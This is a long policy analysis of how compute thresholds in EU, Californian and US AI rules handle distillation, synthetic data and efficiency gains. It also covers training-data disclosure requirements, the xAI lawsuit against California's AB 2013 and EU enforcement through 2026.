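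The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July 2026 bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and does not mention distillation in its definition. It would let the Commerce Department raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. If distillation made models below 10^26 operations more dangerous, the department would need Congress to lower the threshold.

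### The 2026 dispute over unauthorised distillation

In 2026, the debate about distillation in Washington focused mostly on Chinese companies copying American models without permission. In February, Anthropic disclosed that about 24,000 false accounts had sent its Claude models 16 million requests, according to *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Outside observers thought the requests were meant to train rival models. Around the same time, OpenAI told a House committee that people linked to DeepSeek had got around its access limits to collect training material.

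Sixteen million exchanges is 20 times the number of samples DeepSeek used for the models it trained on R1's output, so it is plausibly enough to teach a model a great deal. Generating the exchanges would still have taken only about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, under 2% of the EU threshold, assuming 5,000 tokens per exchange and a teacher that used a trillion parameters on every token. The figures count requests and do not show how much any student model improved.

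Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar responded on 15 April by introducing H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as taking a closed model's capabilities without authorisation to build or improve another model, whether by evading access controls, using false credentials or breaking terms of service that forbid it. As introduced, it would give the government 180 days to identify the foreign entities that had done this. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says it would also create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions against them. The group argues that distillation lets China get around American controls on chip exports, because a developer that copies a model needs fewer chips.

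The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, and the White House science office issued a memorandum on foreign distillation the next day, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) was still urging its passage in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

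Two other bipartisan proposals are more modest. One would have federal officials write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, October 2026). The other would make it easier for AI developers to share information about such attacks (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*).

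Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that as of October the executive branch had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. The list restricts exports to named foreign organisations. Anthropic had meanwhile added its own technical safeguards. According to Martindale, China warned in September of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

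H.R. 8283 would do little for compute thresholds even if it passed. The bill distinguishes between training with and without the permission of the teacher model's owner, and it expressly protects authorised training as legitimate research, although a student model is just as capable if its developer paid for a licence. It also sets no safety duties for student models. Regulators who use compute thresholds would benefit mainly from the bill's government assessment, which must examine how well anyone can detect that one model learned from another.

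### Whether catching the teacher is enough

Supporters of compute thresholds can answer that a threshold does not need to cover every student model. An ability has to appear somewhere first, and if it appears in a model trained with enormous compute, a threshold will cover that model. Epoch AI accepts much of this argument. It expects new capabilities to keep appearing in the models trained with the most compute, and suggests using compute to decide which models deserve scrutiny rather than to predict exactly what they can do.

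DeepSeek's case fits the argument only in part. R1 was built on a model that DeepSeek had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, using an estimated 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the EU threshold. Compute alone would not have flagged R1 or the models trained on its output. But OpenAI had already released a preview of a similar reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and a regulator that had studied it closely would have known what to expect from R1.

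It would have had about four months to prepare, the time between the o1 preview and R1. DeepSeek released R1's students, smaller models that also had the ability, on the same day as R1. Within one company, students can even come out before their teacher. Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025 while it was still training Behemoth, their teacher.

It is hard to establish whether the lag has shrunk since then. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported Anthropic's view in July that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter and was asking for tighter export controls. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) describes how the release of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, made the question more urgent in Washington later that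 month. Neither source shows how much of the catching up is due to distillation. R1-Zero's gains came from reinforcement learning, so rivals can also close a gap by rediscovering a method.

Four months is long enough for a regulator to learn about a new ability. An EU provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training ends, so the Commission can learn about the model before the company releases others trained on its output. New York's law will require large developers to submit summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, by default every three months. A regulator with that information could warn the people most exposed to a new ability, such as those who maintain widely used software, and test cheaper models for that ability as they come out.

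Four months is too short for most changes to the rules. The assessment in H.R. 8283 alone would take up to six months, and a new threshold under the FRONTIER Act could not take effect until at least 180 days after publication. According to 虎嗅网, American policymakers also worry that a distilled model may keep its teacher's ability to help with cyberattacks or weapons but lose the original developer's safeguards. Early warning helps people prepare for such a model, but it places no duties on the company that releases it.

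## Whether training compute still identifies the most capable models

The argument that a threshold only needs to cover the teacher model assumes that new abilities appear first in the models trained with the most compute. For supporters of compute thresholds, this link only has to hold roughly, because they see a threshold as an easy first filter for choosing which models regulators should examine. Later tests of each model would then assess how dangerous it is. The filter can still fail if it misses some of the most capable models, or if it catches so many ordinary ones that regulators cannot examine them all.

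### The case for compute as a filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that more compute has generally produced more capable models, and that greater capability brings greater risk because many abilities have harmful uses as well as good ones. A model that can find software flaws helps attackers as well as the people who fix them. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, and advise regulators to update their thresholds and combine them with other measures. Matteo Pistillo, Heim and two co-authors defend much the same limited role for thresholds in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025).

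Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, give more practical reasons for using training compute. A developer can estimate it while still planning a model, whereas testing abilities requires a finished model. Outsiders, such as the company that rents out the chips, may be able to check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Compute also tracks cost. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip running at 40% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million and 10^26 about $140 million, so most small developers fall below either threshold. Erben and colleagues concede that compute is only loosely linked to ability, but they find that every other measure available before deployment does worse on these points.

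Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known early objection in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (July 2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast, and pointed to small models that outperformed much larger ones released a year or two earlier. The evidence for her position became much stronger two months later, when OpenAI previewed o1.

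### What reasoning training changed

Epoch AI and its co-authors at Google DeepMind compared GPT-4o with o1-high, the version of o1 that generates the longest reasoning before answering. They believe that OpenAI made o1 by giving GPT-4o further training in reasoning. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on the GPQA Diamond science questions and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. They estimate that the scores would barely have moved if OpenAI had used the same amount of compute for more pretraining.

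On these estimates, the two models' training totals differ by at most 10%, so almost any threshold would have covered both or neither. The comparison is uncertain because OpenAI has neither confirmed that o1 started from GPT-4o nor published the training compute for either model. It is also imperfect because some of o1's gain comes from thinking longer when it answers a question, and training totals don't include that compute.

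Figures from Anthropic extend the comparison to later models, using the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 127, o1 142.5 and o3 149, although the three were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining. GPT-4.5, a much larger model that OpenAI released in early 2025, was better at predicting text than any of them but scored only 137. A regulator that ranked these models by pretraining would have put GPT-4.5 first, although it scored 12 points below o3. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that the index scores come from different test configurations, so small gaps between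 models mean little.

Reasoning training may not keep using so little compute. Epoch AI and its co-authors found that the compute used for it had grown about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. If reasoning training starts at a tenth of pretraining compute, one more tenfold increase would bring it level. After that, it would have to compete for the same chips and could not keep growing so fast. The EU and California both count reinforcement learning, so a model's counted compute would rise as reasoning training grew. A developer that had used up the gains available from little compute would again need more compute to improve its models. The article, however, warns that if reasoning training keeps producing large gains per operation, a future model could far exceed the abilities a threshold was meant to catch while using a fraction of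 the compute.

### Anthropic's disclosure

In October 2025, Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, exceeded California's threshold of 10^26 operations, and expected other major developers to cross it soon. Anthropic has since shown that a developer can stay at the frontier without regularly crossing that threshold. On 4 December 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many had used considerably less. He added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high.

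Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, made the same statement on social media that day. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, reports that he also said the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. The totals are therefore low even with the stage that now produces many of the gains included.

Neither man named the models. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of this kind, replied to backslashN with a guess that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are below 10^26 and that Opus 5.0 may be too. He put Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, above 10^26, and said Opus 5.5 probably is as well. He had earlier estimated that the first training of the Opus 4 series took 3 × 10^26 operations. If his new guess is right, that estimate was at least three times too high. By comparison, the two standard estimation methods differ by a factor of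 1.4 when a developer publishes the details.

In California, a developer that has trained at least one model above 10^26 operations counts as a frontier developer, so Anthropic would still have a frontier developer's general duties if Nesov is right about Mythos and Fable. But the duty to publish a report when releasing a new frontier model applies to each model separately, so it would not cover a Claude model below the threshold.

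The disclosure is much less informative about the EU's threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is below the American threshold but at five times the European one. Kaplan's "considerably less" could include some models below 10^25, but the statement does not imply that any frontier Claude model used so little compute.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic's figure includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, but leaving it out would probably not explain the low totals. A model at 5 × 10^25 would reach 10^26 only if generating its data took as much compute as all its other training. For phi-4, an extreme case, it took about a quarter as much. Counting the compute used to train a larger teacher model could make a bigger difference. Nesov speculates that Opus 4.8 learned partly from Mythos 5. If so, Opus 4.8 would be a distilled model, and its own total would omit most of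 the compute behind it.

Public data cannot settle whether training compute still identifies the most capable models. Our World in Data, which charted Epoch AI's estimates on 2 December 2026, lists GPT-6 Astra as the model with the most training compute, at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations. OpenAI released it in September, and it was one of the strongest models of the year, so compute still identifies some of the most capable models. But the top seven models by compute all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, so a regulator that examined only those seven would have missed every Claude model. The ranking may also be incomplete, because about half of the notable models in the data have no compute figure, and many of those are the newest leading models.

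backslashN drew a bleak conclusion for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since a small unmonitored cluster might soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Nesov's answer was that what matters is the compute needed for the most dangerous abilities, which may lie well above what a typical Claude model uses. Suppose Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and methods found since then are three times as efficient. A rival using those methods would still need 10^26 to match it, and more to match its successors. His inputs are guesses, but the reasoning is sound for a regulator that cares only about the most capable model of the moment. It also shows how quickly the margin shrinks, because one more improvement of that size would put a model like Fable 5.0 well below the American threshold.

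### How fast the compute for a given ability falls

Measuring that shrinkage requires comparing models released years apart, which rarely took the same tests. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fit a statistical model that scores AI models' capability and benchmarks' difficulty on one scale. This lets them compare two models with no benchmark in common, as long as other models link the tests those two took. The scores don't rely on any assumption about how capability depends on compute, so the researchers can use them to compare how much compute equally capable models used at different dates. They estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

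At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. The compute needed would fall from the American threshold to the European one in about 15 months.

The estimated rate of progress depends heavily on which models the comparison starts from. Many observers think the developers of Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 used a great deal of compute to make up for less efficient methods. If the first model to reach a level of ability was inefficient, the next one to reach it makes progress look very fast. An estimate that starts from the most efficient model at each date would be lower. Inefficient models still matter to regulators, because they show that a compute threshold can cover a weaker model and miss a stronger one. Llama 3.1 405B, at nearly 4 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the EU threshold. DeepSeek's R1, released six months later, is much better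 at reasoning but used less than a tenth as much compute, which puts it below the threshold.

Other evidence suggests that compute is no longer the main source of progress. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. *My picture of the present in AI*, an online essay, puts their share at perhaps 60% or 80%, but this is one author's judgement. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. This acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. The timing fits the GPT-4o comparison but doesn't prove that reasoning models caused the acceleration, since developers changed many other things in the same period.

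Compute still matters despite these gains. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In his invented example, mixtures of experts might save 10% of the compute at 10^20 FLOP and make training four times as efficient at 10^25. If so, a sixfold yearly gain measured on the largest models would overstate what developers with few chips can achieve. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find and test better algorithms. That is a stronger reason to watch the companies with the most chips than to think that each of their best models took an unusual amount of compute.

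### How much of this is due to synthetic data

None of this evidence isolates the contribution of synthetic data. An efficiency estimate like Ho and colleagues' covers everything that lets a developer reach the same ability with less compute, including better network design, cleaner human text and exercises written by a larger model. Epoch AI and its co-authors list synthetic data, distillation, reward models and reasoning training as separate causes, but they do not estimate how much each contributes, and they write that researchers poorly understand how the causes interact.

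The categories also overlap, because the rollouts in reinforcement learning are synthetic data by any ordinary definition. Synthetic data could be credited with most of the jump from GPT-4o to o1 if rollouts count, or with almost none if only text written by a separate teacher model counts.

DeepSeek's comparison of two versions of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model is the closest to a controlled test. The version trained on R1's outputs scored 25.6 points higher on competition mathematics than the version trained by reinforcement learning alone. This is a good measure of what a strong model's text adds at one late stage of training a fairly small model, but it does not show how much synthetic text adds during the pretraining of a frontier model. Measuring that would require training two large models with the same design and compute, one on human text and one on a mixture of human and synthetic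 text, and recording the compute used to generate the synthetic text. The phi-4 team ran a similar comparison with 13-billion-parameter models, but at the frontier each run would cost many millions of dollars, and a company that paid for one would have little reason to publish the result.

These causes call for different fixes. If algorithms improve, the compute total is still correct, but the same amount of compute produces a more capable model, and a regulator can respond by adjusting the threshold. If a model learns from a teacher model's outputs, the total may be too low, and adjusting the threshold will not help a regulator tell a distilled model from a weak one of the same size. If a model gains ability from longer thinking or from tools, as Claude does in the programming assistant Claude Code, no count of training compute will reflect the gain. Epoch AI and its co-authors write that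 periodic updates could handle better pretraining algorithms alone, but probably not a training process that keeps changing.

Training compute has also never measured how well a developer protects its model. The Carnegie Endowment notes that DeepSeek's recent models fell below California's threshold even though US government tests found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This vulnerability is a real risk, but a developer could leave a model just as vulnerable at any level of compute.

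### How many models a fixed threshold will catch

Some capable models fall below the compute thresholds, but the number of models above them is growing quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many models will be trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It first estimates the size of each year's largest training run from spending on chips, performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumes that the year's other models will be distributed below that maximum in the same proportions as in the past, and counts how many exceed the threshold. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025.

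| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in larger runs stalls | About 10 | 61 |
| Past trends continue | About 30 | 235 |
| Investment booms and spreads to more developers | About 80 | 528 |

The projections count only notable models with their own training run. R1 and the DeepSeek model it was built on count as one, for instance, so a law that treated every released version as a new model would cover far more models. But both forecasts depend on outside estimates of past models' compute. If outsiders overestimated the compute of other developers' models, as they did with Anthropic's, the projected counts for 10^26 are too high, or at least too early.

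A high count is a problem mainly because the threshold is meant to pick out the leading models. Erben and colleagues recommend using thresholds to find the 10 to 20 most advanced. If 200 models exceed the threshold, most will be well behind the leaders, and a regulator will need another way to choose among them. LawAI, a legal research institute, warned California's policy advisers that a fixed threshold could catch systems that no longer deserve attention while missing newer ones that do. It urged them to write a way of updating the threshold into the law.

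### Whether to raise or lower the threshold

Experts who agree on all these trends still disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold, because they have different aims for it. Some want it to track the models nearest the frontier. Our World in Data estimates that notable models' training compute has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, so their threshold has to rise at about that rate. Others want it to catch every model that has reached a fixed, dangerous level of ability. Because efficiency is improving sixfold a year, their threshold has to fall. The table starts both thresholds from the EU's current figure.

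| Years from now | To keep pace with the frontier (FLOP) | To follow a fixed level of ability (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 4.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.8 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 8.0 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

After two years the two thresholds differ by a factor of more than 600. No single number can serve both aims for long.

Erben and colleagues' target of 10 to 20 models belongs to the first aim and implies a threshold of about 10^26 FLOP today. Setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest run's compute would keep the regulator's workload fairly steady, because Epoch AI expects the number of notable models released above that level each year to stay small, reaching only about 11 in 2030 if past trends continue. With GPT-6 Astra as the largest, the threshold would be 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP. But it would probably miss most of the Claude models released in 2026,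 some of which belong among the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues want to find. Their study came out in 2025, before anyone outside Anthropic could have known this.

Anthropic has argued for the lower figure. When it endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, it listed the law's compute threshold among the things to build on. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that US federal rules apply to developers of models that need more than 10^25 FLOP, if those developers also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The company notes that dangerous models may take less compute to train over time, and that adding a threshold based on abilities may then make sense.

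The financial condition makes a low compute threshold workable. Kumar and Manning expect a hundred or more models above 10^25, but many will come from a handful of rich companies, and the rest would be exempt. The proposal suits Anthropic in that it would cover its main rivals and few newcomers. It would also cover many of Anthropic's own models that the 10^26 definition leaves out, so the company was not asking for lighter treatment. The proposal's weakness is that it would miss small developers that distil strong models cheaply, since they would fall below both the compute and financial thresholds.

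The EU can change its threshold without new legislation. Article 51(3) of the AI Act, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend it through a delegated act, a measure the Commission adopts itself, when technological developments make this necessary. The article gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, since they can keep dangerous models below it, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, since cheaper computation puts ordinary models above it. The Act's underlying standard favours raising the threshold, which is meant to catch models with "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve.

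LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, while work on the criteria for systemic risk had moved down the list. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the following months. In December 2026 the threshold is still 10^25. Raising it to 10^26 would shorten the Commission's list, but on Anthropic's figures it would also remove the presumption of systemic risk from most of a leading developer's newest models. The Commission would then have to designate those models one by one.

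## Public disclosure of training data

A distilled model below the compute thresholds can still fall under the training-data rules, which apply to far smaller models. The EU rule covers every general-purpose model, for which the Commission's indicative threshold is 10^23 FLOP, and California's rule has no minimum size. Both require developers to publish a summary of their training data. In principle, that summary could name the teacher model even when the compute total excludes the teacher's compute.

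### What the EU requires

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of a model's training content, using a template from the AI Office. Providers of free, open-source models must do so too. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the template and explains how detailed the summary must be. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones.

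The summary must cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning and alignment. In the first part, the provider identifies the model and places the amount of data in one of three broad ranges. For text, these are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The middle range spans a factor of 10,000. Providers do not have to say how much of the data came from each source, so a reader of the summary could not distinguish phi-4, whose training data was mostly synthetic, from a model whose training data was 1% synthetic.

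The second part lists the sources. How much a provider has to reveal depends on where it got the data.

| Source | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Free public datasets | Name and link for each large one (over 3% of the public data of its type); a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has any, and the type (text, images and so on) |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if they are already publicly known; otherwise a general description |
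| Web pages it scraped | Names and behaviour of its crawlers, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| Data from its users | Whether it used any, and from which services |
| Synthetic data | Whether it used any, the type, and which models generated it |
| Anything else, such as books it scanned | A description in words |

The Commission deliberately required little disclosure for licensed data, because the rights holders are parties to the contract, and the most for datasets anyone can download. According to *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, by the European think tank Open Future, the Commission adopted the think tank's proposed categories but replaced the precise figures Open Future wanted with broad ranges.

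### The entry on synthetic data

For this entry, data is synthetic if the provider, or someone working for it, created the data to train the model directly on another AI model's outputs. Examples include distillation and AI feedback in reinforcement learning. If a general-purpose model on the market generated the data, the provider must name that model and link to its training summary where one exists.

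For any other model, including the provider's own unreleased ones, the provider must give information that includes a general description of the model's training data, if it knows what the data was. The description is required only to the extent that rights holders may need it or that it prevents evasion of the other entries. Without this clause, a company could train a private model on scraped books, have the model write new text, and report only the new text.

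Much generated data falls outside the entry. Using a model to clean or enrich data does not count, such as by writing descriptions of images, one of the Commission's examples. A provider could argue that phi-4's rewritten web pages are enriched human text, although a fully reworded page looks more like a model's output. Rollouts are arguably outside the entry too, because they come from the model being trained rather than another model.

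If a provider buys a ready-made synthetic dataset, it reports it as a private dataset. It must describe the data in general terms, including whether a machine generated it, but it need not name the model. No entry requires the number of synthetic tokens, the prompts, or the human texts that the generating model started from.

### California's AB 2013 and the xAI lawsuit

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to post documentation about their training data on their websites before making a generative AI system available to Californians (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 3111*). The requirement also applies to systems released since the start of 2022.

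*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics that the documentation must cover. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the dates of collection, and whether the data contains copyrighted material or personal information. The developer must also say whether it used synthetic data during development, but it does not have to name the model that generated the data.

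The law firm Goodwin (2026) notes that AB 2013 may also apply to companies that materially modify someone else's model. A small company that fine-tunes an open model on purchased text could therefore have to publish a summary. The law sets no penalties of its own. A state Assembly committee identified California's general unfair competition law as the likely way to enforce it.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law on 29 December 2025. It argues that California is forcing it to speak about how it builds Grok, that the statute is too vague, and that making it reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. As Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports, he found that xAI had not yet shown that it was likely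 to win. He regarded the summaries as probably commercial speech, which American courts protect less strictly than other speech.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI, so xAI still has to comply. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law temporarily, but Lawfare, a legal affairs site, expects the court's choice of test to influence how other courts judge AI transparency laws.

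### What developers have published

Google has published the fullest entry on synthetic data of any leading developer, but it gives little detail. *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family, names "the externally available Gemini 3 family of models" as the source of its synthetic data. Gemini 3 Pro is the first of that family, and Google says that the later members are based on it. The entry does not explain whether Gemini 3 Pro learned from early versions of itself or whether only its successors used synthetic data from Gemini 3. Google links to a list of models in its developer documentation, not to a training summary, and a reader who looked for the generating models' summary would end up back at the same document.

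Google also writes that it "may use" fine-tuned versions of internal models, and models that are not general-purpose, to generate training data. It does not say whether it did so for Gemini 3 Pro or what those models were trained on, although the clause against evasion is meant for such cases. The template requires a list of scraped domain names, but Google mentions only publicly available websites in the educational, government, legal and research sectors.

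The template still made a small difference. In late 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quoted the documentation Google published with Gemini 3 Pro, which listed AI-generated synthetic data among the sources. The 2026 summary at least names a family of models.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in under 300 words. In it, OpenAI writes, "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." That sentence probably satisfies the law's requirement on synthetic data. The business news site PYMNTS compared the document with Anthropic's and found that neither company named a specific dataset.

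Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) gives slightly more detail. The company says that some of its own datasets come from "synthetic distilled data", which suggests that a teacher model produced the data, but the statement's entry on sources and owners does not name one.

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, grades the EU summaries for transparency and usefulness. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* gives the best grades to developers such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, while GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Microsoft's summary for phi-4 ranks last, with a D and an F. Microsoft had already published far more than the EU requires in phi-4's technical report, which gives the data mixture in percentages and names the main teacher model, but it did not include this information in the EU form.

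### How a source disappears

Suppose a company buys a private collection of 100,000 books from a data broker and trains Model A on it. A second company pays to use Model A, has it write 50 billion tokens of stories and exercises, and trains Model B on them. A novelist whose book was in the collection wants to know whether either company used it.

The second company says in its EU summary that it used synthetic text from Model A, and it links to Model A's summary. This is true and complete. The first company says, also truthfully, that it used private datasets containing copyrighted books in English. It does not have to name the collection because the collection is not publicly known. The novelist learns that Model A trained on some books and that Model B trained on Model A's text, but cannot find out whether the 100,000 books include theirs because there is no public list of titles.

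California's summaries would reveal even less, because the second company could say only that it used synthetic data. The novelist would then have no reason to look at Model A.

The outcome depends on how the first company got the books. If it downloaded them as a large public dataset, EU rules would require it to name and link to the dataset, and the novelist could check the contents. If it scraped them from a website with a lot of text, it would have to list the site's domain name. Readers can't identify the source when the teacher model's disclosure is weak and the student model's summary refers only to the teacher.

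The novelist may also be unable to trace the data back through the teacher. A teacher that was on the market before August 2025, such as phi-4's main teacher, GPT-4o, may not have a summary until August 2027. If the second company had rented an unreleased model, it would have to describe that model's training data only if it knew what the data was, and the model's owner would have little reason to tell it. If it had bought the stories from a broker, it would not have to name Model A. And if a third company trained Model C on Model B's output, the novelist would have to follow three summaries to reach the same dead end.

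Copyright law determines whether the second company owes the novelist anything, but the novelist cannot easily make a claim without knowing that the book was in the collection.

### Partial disclosure and trade secrets

Supporters of disclosure argue that incomplete information is still useful. A website owner who knows the name of a developer's crawler can block it. An illustrator can use the collection dates to check whether a drawing is too recent to have been included. The Knight Institute at Columbia University told the Ninth Circuit, in a brief announced in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), that disclosure laws help people make informed choices about systems whose makers control most of the information about them.

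These benefits are much smaller for synthetic data. Developers now use it so widely that a reader learns almost nothing from a "yes" in that entry. A researcher studying how models inherit errors from teacher models would need to know which model generated the data and what share of the training tokens it supplied. California requires developers to disclose neither, and the EU requires only the first, with exceptions.

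*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares these rules with nutrition labels and argues that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work. That criticism applies well to the synthetic data entries.

xAI's objection is that a developer's choice of data is valuable because rivals do not know it. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its description of AB 2013 as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". In a later brief, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could show competitors what to collect. California replies that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

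*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, from the advocacy group CAIDP, objects that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted work as its own secret. This is only partly convincing, since a list can be a trade secret even if everything on it belongs to someone else. Before the Commission wrote its template, Open Future (2024) argued more carefully that trade secrets should not be a blanket justification for withholding information that people have a legitimate reason to see.

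For synthetic data, xAI's argument is strongest against publishing prompts, filters and seed texts, because a rival could copy them directly. It is weak against naming the teacher model, since few models are good enough to be worth learning from and a rival could guess most of them. A developer may also want to hide the teacher because the developer broke its owner's terms of service, as Anthropic and OpenAI have accused others of doing, but fear of being sued or sanctioned does not make the teacher's identity a trade secret. The European Commission gives information about distillation as an example of what the summaries should reveal, so that companies can better understand how others have used their models.

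### EU enforcement since August 2026

The number of summaries grew as 2 August approached, when the AI Office's powers to enforce the duty took effect, and has kept growing since. In March, according to Tech Policy Press, OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published any. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 on 7 August, and by early December the group had found 80. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary in August, but Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek have since published theirs.

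The count overstates progress on current models. Twelve of the 16 summaries that AIAL has yet to grade are for Microsoft models, including old ones such as phi-1.5 whose summaries were not due until August 2027. AIAL also lists 46 models that it believes need a summary but lack one, up from 20 in August. The list includes GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, but it is preliminary, and a developer could argue that one summary covers several related models.

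Quality seems to have improved less. In August, AIAL gave most summaries a C for transparency and between a C- and a D for usefulness. It found that no provider had listed the websites it scraped. It also found unclear wording about synthetic data, despite the explicit fields for it. The December grades for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are mostly in the same range.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports that they went to more than 30 providers. Some questions were about safety. Questions about copyright and transparency went especially to companies that had not published summaries or had stayed out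 of voluntary talks with the AI Office. A provider that gives misleading answers risks a fine.

By early December, the AI Office was still investigating whether providers had met the duty to publish summaries. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism that the Commission was enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources. The Commission's best-known follow-up questions, sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in November, concerned safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to go beyond requests, with measures up to fines and removing models from the market. The letter also urged the EU to build the capacity to check what providers declare.

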